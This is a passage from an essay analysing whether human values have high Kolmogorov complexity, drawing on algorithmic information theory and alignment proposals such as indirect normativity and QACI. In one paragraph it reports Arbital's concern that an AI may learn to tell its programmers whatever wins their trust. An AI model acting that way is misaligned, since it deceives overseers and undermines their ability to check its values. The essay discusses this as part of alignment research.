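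The imaginary conversation about worthwhile happiness, in which an AI keeps asking questions that the earlier answers didn't settle, is supposed to show that the definitions are long. But what the AI fails to predict gives an upper bound on complexity, not a lower one. Take a program for the AI and add a record of the answers it got wrong. Together they reproduce the whole specification, so

$$K(V) \le K(\text{AI}) + (\text{bits in the corrections}) + c.$$

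A hundred yes-or-no corrections add at most about a hundred bits to the description. A better AI might have needed fewer corrections, just as someone who knows what a circle is can work out the digits of pi without being told them.

Arbital compares specifying human values to hand-writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which it regards as impossible. Programmers instead write a fairly short training program and give it photographs. The difficulty of writing the rule by hand is therefore good evidence that an AI needs data, but weaker evidence about how short a description could be.

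### Failed reductions and the evolutionary explanation

To support incompressibility, the Arbital article also cites failed attempts to reduce human values to something simple. Besides Bentham's, it mentions one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom it accuses of trying to reduce all human value to the compression of sensory information.

Schmidhuber's stated claim in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) was narrower. The paper sets out to explain essential aspects of beauty, curiosity, art, science and jokes. In his theory, observers find data more beautiful when they can compress it better, and find it interesting while their compression is improving. Suppose a listener needs 10,000 bits to store a piece of music at first, and 6,000 after noticing that the second half is a variation on the first. The 4,000 bits saved measure how interesting the discovery was. If the next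 hearing reveals nothing new, the listener won't find it interesting. Television static never becomes interesting, because it has no pattern to learn.

This has some appeal as an account of why people get bored with a tune, but it would be terrible as an AI's only goal. The AI could manufacture endless files that look random, discover the short rule behind each one and collect its reward in a world without people. The failure of this one proposal doesn't show that every short proposal would fail as a goal for an AI.

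Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* offers an explanation of why such reductions fail. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies a gene leaves, including copies in relatives. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of fitness before the twentieth century, and people willingly use contraception. The brains of early animals couldn't work out that eating fat now would help them survive the winter and have offspring later, but animals that simply enjoyed fat left more descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get the things they already enjoyed. Rebuilding their motivation around fitness would have required a complete redesign, and evolution works by small changes. Yudkowsky describes the result as one pure utility function splintering into "a thousand shards of desire".

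The essay accepts that a creature could in principle care only about fitness. Such a creature would eat because it knew that starvation prevents reproduction, and be curious because it knew that unexplored questions sometimes turn out to matter. So having many separate desires is a consequence of how evolution builds brains, not a requirement for intelligent life.

This is the best argument for the complexity claim, because it can supply the fact about history that the repaired counting argument needs. If the phrase is taken literally, and each of a thousand desires has a strength that was equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, independently of the rest, then $m$ is 10,000, and human values almost certainly take close to 10,000 bits or more to describe. That is about a third of a page of Python, not including the code to define what the desires are for.

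The essay doesn't give such a figure, and the true number could be far lower or higher. Any animal that has to eat will probably enjoy eating, so hunger adds few bits. Only details that could easily have been different, such as how much novelty people like or what they find funny, add many bits. The size of the human genome gives an upper bound for the inherited part, but no lower bound. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so inherited values take at most about six billion bits, plus the length of a program that describes how a genome and an environment produce a person.

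### The comparison with reasoning about facts

Arbital contrasts ethics with truth-finding, which it says might in principle need only two rules, to prefer simpler hypotheses and to prefer hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to solve problems such as finding fruit and recognizing poisonous snakes, yet those brains went on to discover general relativity. If ethics had a similarly simple core, an AI that learned to act well on a varied set of moral problems would probably act well on very different ones. Arbital holds that ethics has no such core, so success on familiar problems is little guarantee of success on new ones. It recommends being suspicious of an AI that seems to get moral answers right without any clear way of having learned them, because the AI has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

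The comparison isn't quite fair. The two rules are a method for finding facts, and they contain no facts themselves. A scientist who follows them still has to look at the world, and an encyclopedia of what scientists have found is not short. The equivalent in ethics would be a method for finding out what people value by looking at people, which Arbital's thesis sets aside as "meta". On equal terms, facts and values may have the same structure, with long results and a short method that needs a lot of data. (The rule about simpler hypotheses also needs a reference machine before it means anything exact.)

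Beliefs and values still differ in whether an AI has a reason to correct them, though this isn't a difference in description length. An AI has a reason to correct false beliefs about snakes, because they will cause it trouble whatever it wants, but it has no such reason to correct the wrong values, since by its own standards nothing is wrong.

The comparison also weakens the argument from failed reductions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that some philosophers take the long, unsuccessful search for agreed moral principles as a sign that there are none to find. It then points out that such failures are common in philosophy, including in the analysis of knowledge, truth and probability. So if a failed search is strong evidence that ethics has no simple core, it should also be strong evidence that reasoning about facts has none. Anyone who uses both arguments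 has to explain why failure is stronger evidence in ethics.

### Monists and the single principle

A monist about value thinks that only one thing is good for its own sake. Hedonists, who say that this is pleasure, have existed since Epicurus, although most philosophers who have written on the question have not been hedonists. Hedonists can best reply to the complexity claim by first accepting that people want many separate things and that evolution explains why. But a desire that exists only because it once happened to go along with reproduction seems a poor reason to think its object is good. A hedonist can thus use Yudkowsky's account to dismiss most of Frankena's list while agreeing that human preferences are complex.

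Hedonists can also explain why everyday morality has so many rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why an action is right, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is the standard of success on the stock market, but it is nearly useless for choosing shares, so investors do better with guides such as diversifying. A large and untidy set of guides can follow from a very short standard, as the moves of perfect chess follow from the rules of the game, because the untidiness may come from facts about the world.

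Arbital's objection about freedom still applies, since a powerful AI with this standard would produce the brains set to maximum happiness. A consistent hedonist replies that this would be a good outcome, and measuring program length cannot settle whether they are right.

Hedonism's goal, "maximise pleasure", is short in English, but a program needs a test for which physical systems feel pleasure and how much. In Arbital's imaginary conversation, the AI first proposes tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, and a hedonist who thinks these feel nothing has to say what they lack. Hedonism has a short specification if a simple law connects physical processes to feelings. But if pleasure depends on intricate details of animal brains, the specification could be as long as the definition of friendship would be on Arbital's account.

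A principle defined in purely mathematical terms avoids this. In their 2019 book chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose that organised complexity is what has value in itself, and they identify it with Charles Bennett's logical depth. The depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow, and so is a random string, because its shortest program simply prints it. An object is deep if producing it takes a long computation and there is no simpler way to get it. Living things, symphonies, books and scientific theories are supposed to be deep, as products of a long history that would be hard to rebuild.

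Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote systems that increase it. The definition doesn't mention humans, because they want an ethics that a robot or an extraterrestrial could also adopt. They also want it to account for values that human societies share, such as condemning murder and theft and approving of health, friendship and freedom.

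This is a serious candidate for a short specification. Defining logical depth takes little more than defining the reference machine, although nobody can compute depth in general. However, Vidal and Delahaye count the digits of pi as deep, and they present Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of its transactions, as a concrete link between logical depth and intrinsic value. An AI with this goal would have a reason to protect a rainforest, but it might achieve the goal far better by turning the rainforest into computers that calculate digits. Logical depth does not distinguish a computation that somebody experiences from one that nobody does. Most people would regard a future of unconscious calculation as close to worthless, so the proposal does not describe their values, even if it has merits as a revision of them.

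### Whether morality can be codified

Philosophers separately debate whether morality follows principles at all. Generalists think it does, and particularists deny it. Particularists often argue from holism, the view that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive.

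Holism is important for the complexity claim because the way values interact can take far more bits than the values themselves. Take Frankena's eighteen entries, and suppose that each one either counts or does not, depending on which of the others are present. If each entry can only be switched off by particular other entries, one at a time, a table of these relations has 18 × 17 = 306 yes-or-no answers. If every combination of the other seventeen can matter in its own way, the table needs

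$$18 \times 2^{17} \approx 2.4 \text{ million}$$

answers. If the answers follow no pattern, $K$ is close to the size of the table. So a list of eighteen goods might need a few hundred bits for its interactions or a few million, and holism by itself doesn't say which. Generalists make a similar point when they reply that a consideration can depend on context and still do so according to rules.

Some particularists go further than the complexity claim. In Richard Holton's version, no finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. Selim Berker attributes to particularists the view that no finite expression gives the overall verdict for every combination of reasons. If that were true of $V$, no program would compute it, and its complexity would be infinite, not just high. A working program of a billion bits would refute this kind of particularism but would be compatible with the complexity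 claim.

The best-known argument that there must be a pattern comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They point out how much moral judgement depends on descriptive facts. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, then learn that many more people died as a result and change them back. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument about learning as follows. People are finite and learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to cases they have never met. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common that people have picked up.

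This supports a finite description, but not necessarily a short one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern could be "enormously complex". Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has been able to state one. Garfield uses this to argue that there is no pattern. But someone convinced that there is one could use the premise about learning to conclude that it must be short, which would be a direct argument against the complexity claim.

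That argument fails because learners don't start with nothing. Let $B$ be a description of a newborn's brain, including how it learns, and let $D$ be all the experience from which a child picks up moral concepts. If $V$ is what the child ends up with, then

$$K(V) \le K(B) + K(D) + c.$$

Ten thousand corrections of the form "that was wrong" contain at most 10,000 bits. If no other experience mattered, $K(V|B)$ would be at most about 10,000 bits, but $K(B)$ could still be very large. Fast learning shows that a child needs little information *beyond* what the brain already provides.

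Tsu also collects accounts of competence that require no common feature. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. John Horty describes concepts in terms of defaults, such as "birds fly", which further information can override. These accounts contradict Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but they don't make values uncodifiable in the sense relevant to $K$. A stored set of typical cases with a measure of similarity is a program, and so is a list of defaults with exceptions.

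John McDowell's view fits the complexity claim best. He thinks the actions a moral word applies to may have nothing in common except that people with a shared way of life respond to them in the same way. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety, while an outsider who has watched it several times still has no idea why it counts as one. If McDowell is right, a program that had to recognise such acts without observing humans any further would need to contain much of a description of the people who respond to them this way. The program could be very short if it could consult those people.

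## Short programs that take very long to run

A program could simulate the universe from its beginning, find the humans in it and work out their values from there, without storing a description of human beings. Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on running time, so such a program counts even if no computer could ever finish running it. This is the best argument against the literal claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

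The program has three parts. $P$ describes the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, $\ell$ gives a location in the simulation, and $E$ is an extraction rule that turns the physical state at that location into a utility function. Together they output $V$, so

$$K(V) \le K(P) + K(\ell) + K(E) + c.$$

### Finding a human in a simulated universe

The location is surprisingly cheap. The observable universe has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres and is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so there are roughly $10^{98}$ ways to choose one cubic metre during one second. Even a choice among $10^{100}$ locations takes only

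$$\log_2(10^{100}) \approx 332 \text{ bits},$$

which is about as much storage as 42 characters of text.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter does a similar calculation to compare theories of the whole universe, adding up the description lengths of the initial conditions, the laws and the observer's location. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) defines the third item more broadly, as a description of how to extract our subjective experience from the computed universe. For human values, this description corresponds to $\ell$ and $E$ together.

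A program that simulates the universe's history up to the present must specify when to stop. This takes few bits because the universe is young, and its age in seconds can be written in only 59 bits. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a system that has reached equilibrium and then kept running for an immense, random length of time. A program that reproduces that system's present state by simulating its history must contain the exact number of steps, and writing down that number takes about as many bits as listing the state itself.

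The program could also leave out the laws of physics if our universe is computable. Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes a short program that runs every computable universe, which would include ours. But the location would then have to specify which universe to look in, and according to Hutter, the full description would be a constant number of bits longer than one that starts from the right laws.

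### Accidents of history

Suppose, for illustration, that the laws and a simple initial state take 10,000 bits, and that they determine everything that happens afterwards. The bound on human values is then 10,332 bits plus the length of the extraction rule.

A similar bound holds for anything else in such a universe. If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes the results in a notebook, a program can simulate the universe until the notebook is filled and then read the results from it. The record would have a complexity of perhaps 20,000 bits instead of a million, and the tosses would only look random, as the digits of pi do.

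If quantum events are truly random, the program must either contain their outcomes or simulate every possible history and use extra bits to specify ours. Either way, it must include the bits that pick out our values from all those evolution could have produced. The simulation argument therefore doesn't refute the historical argument based on *Thou Art Godshatter*. It does show that having many seemingly unrelated desires doesn't prove that human values require a long description, because a simple deterministic history could also produce them.

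### The extraction rule

Most of the dispute is about $K(E)$. A simulation gives the positions of particles or the values of fields, but none of these are labeled as preferences. By the figures above, a one-page Python program (32,000 bits) has about 21,700 bits, or 2,700 characters, left for the extraction rule. If a correct rule fits in that space, the claim that human values don't fit into a page of code is false. Nobody has written a generally accepted extraction rule of any length.

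Reading off what a person does would be much easier, but it gives her policy, including the late coffee that she regrets.

The rule might not even need a theory of values. Suppose that some future civilisation works out $V$ and stores it as a file. The program could simulate history up to that point and copy the file, so $E$ would only have to describe how to read the storage device. Anyone who expects this to happen and thinks that the universe is deterministic and has a short description should conclude that $K(V)$ is low. This wouldn't help a programmer today, who doesn't know where the file will be.

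Even reading a file is hard to define formally. QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") is a proposal for giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson set out a version that they believe has most of the critical details filled in. It locates a piece of data in a model of the world, replaces it with a different question and finds the answer that would have followed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a function that splits a world into the piece of data and everything else. When applied to arbitrary other worlds, the function would return garbage nearly every time, but the hope is that the correct cases outweigh the noise.

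### Indirect normativity

An extraction rule could also leave ethical judgements to the person it finds. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* starts from the view that its author's utility function probably has no simple specification. It defines a world's utility as how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity.

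*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turns the idea into a precise goal. The definition starts with neuroimaging data from one person and specifies a brute-force search for a mathematical model of the brain that explains the data. It then places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power to work out what should be done. Christiano explains in the LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* that this process would output a number, which the AI would try to control. He didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

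The instructions in this definition are short, but the brain data could take up billions of bits. The proposal therefore suggests only that $K(V|h)$ is low, where $h$ is the data, and does not settle whether $K(V)$ is low. To get a short program for $V$, we would have to replace the data with a simulated universe and a location in it, and use the imaginary deliberation as $E$.

The deliberation might also fail to produce the right values. Participants in the discussion pointed out that somebody with complete control over their surroundings might put off the question forever, or that their values might drift before they answered it. Christiano expected the person to begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, but admitted that learning they were hypothetical could change the person's views on how much hypothetical people matter morally.

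*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that ethical decisions are hidden in the details of the model. For example, hunger makes the paper's author less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer from hunger also seems to be part of what makes people care about others, which is a reason to include it. Choosing how long to run the simulation raises the same problem. A switch for hunger takes one bit and a number of years takes perhaps ten, so these choices add little to $K(E)$, but a wrong one could make the extraction rule give a completely different result.

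### The machine with a hundred states

Arbital accepts that a very short program for finding value might exist. Its example is a Turing machine (a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with perhaps 100 internal states. It would re-run entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that ended up relatively similar to humanity.

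A machine with 100 states and two symbols is tiny. Its table has 200 entries, and each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move, and one of 100 states to enter or an instruction to stop. The whole table takes

$$200 \times \log_2(2 \times 2 \times 101) \approx 1{,}730 \text{ bits},$$

or roughly a twentieth of a page of Python.

This would not refute Arbital's thesis, because its truth condition covers only "viable and acceptable" methods of AI development. The machine is not viable because it needs an unrealistic amount of computing power. It is not acceptable because running it would involve what the article calls mindcrime, harming conscious beings inside a computation. *Computation Hazards* explains that a program that models people accurately enough to predict them might create simulated people who can suffer. This machine would create a hundred billion species of them and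 discard nearly all.

These are good reasons not to build the machine, but they have nothing to do with description length. The LessWrong wiki's version of the claim is stated only in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. If the machine existed and the species it selected had exactly our values, the wiki's claim would be false.

Such a match is unlikely if evolution settles many details of human values by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no details, each settled at random and independently in every species. A typical alien species would agree with us on 5,000 of them, and the best match among a hundred billion species would agree on only about 5,335. The machine could therefore succeed only if evolution reliably produces most of what matters to us, or if large differences in detail do little harm. Anyone who thinks human values are both full of accidents and fragile should doubt that it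 would work.

### Charging for running time

If the trouble with these programs is that they take too long, we could include time in the measure. Leonid Levin's version, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min\{|p| + \log_2 t : L(p) = x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. Suppose a search runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program $p$ that takes $t$ steps to run then finishes after about $2^{|p|} \times t$ steps of the search, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is $|p| + \log_2 t$.

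Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations on $10^{90}$ bits, and that an accurate simulation needs at least as many as the universe has used. Take $10^{120}$ as the running time. Then

$$\log_2(10^{120}) \approx 399.$$

Simulating the entire history of the universe adds only 399 bits to Kt. If human values look simple under $K$, they will usually look simple under Kt too.

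Lloyd's operations are quantum operations, and the known general methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the system. For $10^{90}$ quantum bits, the logarithm of the running time could be around $10^{90}$, far more than the length of any plausible list of human values. The figure of 399 bits therefore assumes either that the reference machine is a quantum computer or that a much coarser simulation would reproduce people and their values.

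A hard time limit has a greater effect than a logarithmic charge. The complexity of $x$ under a limit of $t$ steps is

$$K^t(x) = \min\{|p| : L(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second can perform about $10^{27}$ in thirty years. If that is the limit, the simulation exceeds it by a factor of $10^{93}$. The following comparison assumes that a stored copy of $V$ takes a million bits and that the extraction rule takes 10,000.

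| Program for $V$ | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log of time | Finishes within $10^{27}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a stored copy | 1,000,000 | $10^6$ | 1,000,020 | Yes |
| Simulate the universe | 20,332 | $10^{120}$ | 20,731 | No |

$K$ and Kt both favour the simulation by a wide margin, while the time limit excludes it. Other programs may lie between the two. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several ways for a program to predict what a person will type next: it could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. A smaller simulation runs faster, but its starting state contains more detail and takes more bits to describe. (Limiting or charging for time does not solve the separate problem of telling a person's values from her mistakes.)

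A time limit also makes complexity computable. To find $K^t(x)$, we can run every program up to the length of a stored copy for $t$ steps and ignore the ones that haven't finished. The Berry argument no longer gives a contradiction, because the program that searches for a complex string takes more than $t$ steps and so doesn't count. A proof that $K^t(V)$ is above 20,000 bits could therefore exist in ordinary mathematics, but we would still need to have $V$, and checking the programs one by one would mean running about $2^{20{,}000}$ of them.

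### Deep values

If the shortest program for human values takes an enormous time to run, "deep" describes them better than "complex". The word is meant in the sense of Bennett's logical depth, which Vidal and Delahaye wanted to use as a standard of value. The exact definition has a margin of $s$ bits:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : L(p) = x,\; |p| - K(p) < s\}.$$

Here $T(p)$ is the running time of $p$, and the condition admits only programs that cannot be compressed by $s$ bits or more. Without this condition, every string would be shallow, because a program could contain a copy of the string and simply print it.

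The million-bit copy in the example is compressible by about 980,000 bits, because the simulation produces the same string from 20,332 bits. If $s$ is 1,000, the copy is too compressible to qualify, and the depth of $V$ is about $10^{120}$ steps unless a faster program qualifies. Bennett interprets depth to mean that any account of how the object arose in less time needs at least $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions.

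Depth can vary independently of $K$. A record of random coin tosses has high $K$ but is shallow. The complete table of perfect chess moves has low $K$ and is probably very deep, since nobody knows a short program that produces it quickly.

Human values could resemble either the coin tosses or the chess table. If our desires depend mostly on random events in evolution, then $K(V)$ is high and our values need not be deep. If they follow from simple laws through a long history, then $K(V)$ is low and they are deep. Values may also be a mixture, with some features that take a long computation and others that are accidental. In all these cases, a philosopher would find a long list of goods that don't reduce to one another, and a programmer couldn't fit our values into a page of code. These two observations are the usual evidence that values are complex, but they are equally good evidence that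 values are deep.

### Which time limit?

With a time limit, the claim is that no program shorter than $n$ bits outputs $V$ within $t$ steps. This version is closer to what a programmer needs to know, and the simulation of the universe is no longer a counterexample if $t$ is small enough. But it requires choosing $t$ as well as $n$ and the reference machine. The claim could be true for $10^{27}$ steps and false for $10^{120}$, and nothing about human values makes one of these the correct limit.

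The exact definition of a step matters less. Switching between the usual kinds of Turing machine changes a program's running time by at most a factor of roughly the logarithm of that time, which is about 90 for $10^{27}$ steps. The purpose of the limit matters much more. If $t$ represents how many steps people can feasibly compute, it will rise as computers improve, and values that were complex in 2026 might later count as simple even though the values themselves had not changed.

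A limit on running time can also exclude a definition that an AI could use. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. Counting them would be hopeless, but mathematicians can use the prime number theorem to estimate the number with an error of about one part in $10^{30}$. Similarly, an AI might conclude, without simulating any of the deliberation, that the imaginary person would condemn torture. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI on this basis and argues that a definition can pick out human values even if nobody could ever compute it. A commenter replied that the AI might make a catastrophic mistake while it was still too limited to understand its goal.

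An objection in *formalizing value extrapolation* shows that this kind of reasoning is not always possible. The definition could replace the neuroimaging data with a cryptographic hash (a string computed from the data that is practically impossible to reverse) and begin with a brute-force search for the data that match it. If the hash is long enough to rule out false matches, the new definition specifies the same goal as the original. We could still say that torture is probably bad according to this goal, because we know where the hash came from, but an AI that had only the formal definition could not work this out unless it broke the hash.

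## Measures that count every program or set noise aside

Even with a limit on running time, K depends only on the shortest allowed program. K is also highest for objects with no pattern. Both features make K an awkward measure of how complicated human values are, and people have proposed fixes for each.

### Adding up the programs

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the exclusive use of the shortest program in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. In his view, having many programs is another way for an object to be simple. His alternative adds up the weight of every program for $x$:

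$$K_\Sigma(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{p\,:\,L(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

If $x$ has only one program, $K_\Sigma(x)$ is that program's length. If it has two programs of 17 bits, their combined weight is $2 \times 2^{-17} = 2^{-16}$, so $K_\Sigma(x)$ is 16 bits. Similarly, 256 programs of $n$ bits give $n - 8$ bits.

The sum is the probability that the machine outputs $x$ when coin tosses supply its program. (No program may be the beginning of another, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1.) Suppose that one 4-bit program predicts that the next bit of a sequence is 0, and three 5-bit programs predict that it is 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but the weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff induction gives 1 a probability of 60%.

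Soares was thinking of arbitrary conventions, such as where a program that draws a three-dimensional scene puts the zero point. It could be in the centre of the room or in a corner. Stating the choice takes extra bits, but any other choice would have worked equally well, and he thinks such bits shouldn't count as complexity.

Adding a constant of a million random digits to the café customer's utilities shifted their zero point and raised K by about 3.3 million bits, but it didn't change her preferences. One alternative is to count every program that represents her preferences, whatever constant it adds. A program with a million-digit constant has about $2^{-3.3\text{ million}}$ times the weight of one without a constant, but there are about $2^{3.3\text{ million}}$ such constants, so together these programs weigh nearly as much as the short one. Taking the minimum over all equivalent utility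 functions, as $K_{\text{pref}}$ does, gives almost the same answer with less work.

### The coding theorem

Commenters told Soares that this agreement is general. For finite strings, the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends on the machine but not on the string, and Soares added the correction to his post. The result is the coding theorem, which Levin first proved in 1974:

$$K(x) - c \;\le\; K_\Sigma(x) \;\le\; K(x).$$

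The second inequality holds because the shortest program contributes one of the terms in the sum. To prove the first, we have to show that a string with many long programs also has a short one. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) states the central idea that if $k$ programs of $n$ bits output $x$, then some program of about $n - \log_2 k$ bits does too. A proof in *the coding theorem a link between complexity and probability* constructs the short program as follows.

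1. Run all programs in parallel. Whenever a program $p$ finishes and prints $x$, add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total for $x$.
2. Whenever the total for $x$ passes a new threshold $2^{-m}$, reserve a codeword of $m+1$ bits for $x$, making sure that no codeword is the beginning of another.
3. To decode a codeword, repeat the whole process until it reserves that codeword, then print the string.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a small example. A 4-bit program finishes first and prints 01, which gets the first free 5-bit codeword, 00000. A 5-bit program then prints 11011, which gets 000010. When a 3-bit program later prints 11011, that string gets a second, shorter codeword of 4 bits.

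Suitable codewords exist as long as their weights, $2^{-\text{length}}$, add up to at most 1. The last codeword for $x$ has a weight of at most half the final total for $x$, the one before it at most a quarter, and so on, so their weights add up to no more than that total. The totals for all strings add up to at most 1, since they are probabilities, so the codewords never run out. The last codeword is at most two bits longer than $K_\Sigma(x)$, so $c$ is about the length of the decoder.

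The decoder has to contain an interpreter and some bookkeeping. In a small language such as Tromp's, whose self-interpreter takes 210 bits, a few thousand bits would probably be enough. If $K(V)$ is a million bits, Soares's measure is then more than 99% of $K(V)$, so replacing K with it doesn't affect the complexity claim.

Soares points out that even with a constant of only 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could outweigh the best short one by a factor of 1,024. He suspects that this happens with the laws of physics, which allow many equivalent descriptions. A factor that large matters when asking which programs account for most of the probability of our observations, but not when asking how many bits human values take.

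### Functions, infinite sets and sets of goals

Soares defined his measure for functions, such as sorting a list, which programmers can implement in many ways. The coding theorem is about finite strings. Its proof adds each program's weight to the string the program outputs, and that string is certain only once the program finishes. A utility function over infinitely many outcomes has no final output, so the proof does not apply to it.

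The closest results concern sets of whole numbers. A program enumerates a set if it eventually prints every member and nothing else, even if it runs forever. A computable utility function can be enumerated this way, because a program can print an endless list of outcomes with their utilities, and anyone can find an outcome's utility by waiting for it to appear.

Let $D$ be the length of the shortest program that enumerates a set, and let $H$ be minus $\log_2$ of the probability that a machine fed with random bits enumerates it. In the 1970s Robert Solovay proved that $D$ is at most about $3H$. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) lowers this bound to $2H$, apart from logarithmic terms. The $2H$ bound was already known for finite sets. The best possible factor is between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown.

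So the proven bound is a factor rather than a constant. A utility function with an $H$ of a million bits might, as far as anyone has proved, need a program of two million bits. For endless sequences that a machine prints bit by bit, Péter Gács showed that no constant bound exists, but a weaker bound in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* limits the gap to the complexity of the number $K_\Sigma$, plus a constant. If $K_\Sigma$ is about a million, its complexity is only around 20 bits. None of these gaps would make complex values simple.

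For a *set* of acceptable goals, the two ways of counting can give completely different results. Suppose, artificially, that the acceptable goals were exactly the million-bit strings that no shorter program outputs. Even the simplest acceptable goal would take at least a million bits. But a routine of perhaps 200 bits can copy the next million coin tosses to the output, and at least half of the results would be acceptable, so a random program would produce an acceptable goal with a probability of at least $2^{-201}$. MIRI's remark about randomly generated utility functions concerns this probability, whereas Arbital's thesis concerns the length of the shortest acceptable description, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

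### A rule with exceptions

A ranking of 1,000 outcomes drawn at random takes

$$\log_2(1000!) \approx 8{,}530 \text{ bits},$$

and almost certainly has no description that is much shorter. A moral theory that fits into 3,000 bits and ranks the same outcomes has a much lower K, though it is the one that gives reasons for its ranking. People who call human values complex usually mean that there is a lot to understand about them. A high K is equally compatible with there being a lot to memorise and nothing to understand.

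Two-part codes separate these possibilities. The first part describes a model, which is a set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. The second part gives the position of $x$ in that set. The total length is

$$K(S) + \log_2 |S|.$$

Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) write in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the purpose of such a split is to extract the meaningful information and leave the rest as accidental noise.

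Take a person who judges each of 1,000 outcomes to be acceptable or unacceptable. A rule of 200 bits reproduces her verdicts except for 50, which follow no pattern. Writing out all the verdicts takes 1,000 bits. With the rule, the description needs 200 bits for the rule, 10 bits for the number of exceptions, and

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{50} \approx 282 \text{ bits}$$

to say which outcomes they are, or 492 bits in all. The model $S$ is the set of all lists of verdicts that differ from the rule in exactly 50 places.

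The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses between statistical models by selecting the one with the shortest total description. Here it selects the rule, at 492 bits against 1,000 for the plain list. If there were more than about 240 exceptions, describing them along with the rule would take more bits than the plain list, and MDL would select the list.

If no shorter description exists, K counts all 492 bits as part of the person's values, and so does Soares's measure, up to the constant. A two-part code puts about 210 bits into the model and treats the other 282 as noise. The exceptions set aside as noise may include both slips that she would take back and her firmest convictions. Each exception takes between five and six bits, whether it concerns torture or the taste of a soup, because the split depends on pattern and not on importance. For the same reason, a regular habit that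 she regrets would go into the model.

### Sophistication

The sophistication of a string is, roughly, the length of the model in its best two-part code. The definition, which *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) credits to Moshe Koppel, allows a slack of $c$ bits:

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_S \{K(S) : K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

This measure is about 210 bits for the rule with 50 exceptions, assuming no simpler model does as well. It is tiny for the random ranking, because the set of all rankings is an adequate model and a short program can list them all.

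The slack $c$ can greatly affect sophistication. If $c$ is above 508 in the example, the set of all possible lists of 1,000 verdicts also qualifies as a model, and the sophistication drops from 210 bits to almost zero. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that sophistication can be unstable even when $c$ changes by a constant number of bits. A variant called coarse sophistication is more robust because it adds the slack to the score as a penalty.

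A model must also be a finite set, or a program that always finishes. *Meaningful Information*, by Paul Vitányi, explains that otherwise the reference machine itself would be a model for every string, with the string's shortest program as the second part, so all the information would count as noise. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) reports that the measure is nearly the same whether the models are finite sets, computable probability distributions or functions that always return a value.

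This is a problem for the evolutionary argument, which gave a K of about 10,000 bits or more for a thousand desires with randomly set strengths. The set of all value systems with those desires and *any* strengths is a good model, so those 10,000 bits only specify a position in that set. Sophistication includes the definitions of the desires but leaves out the random part of their strengths.

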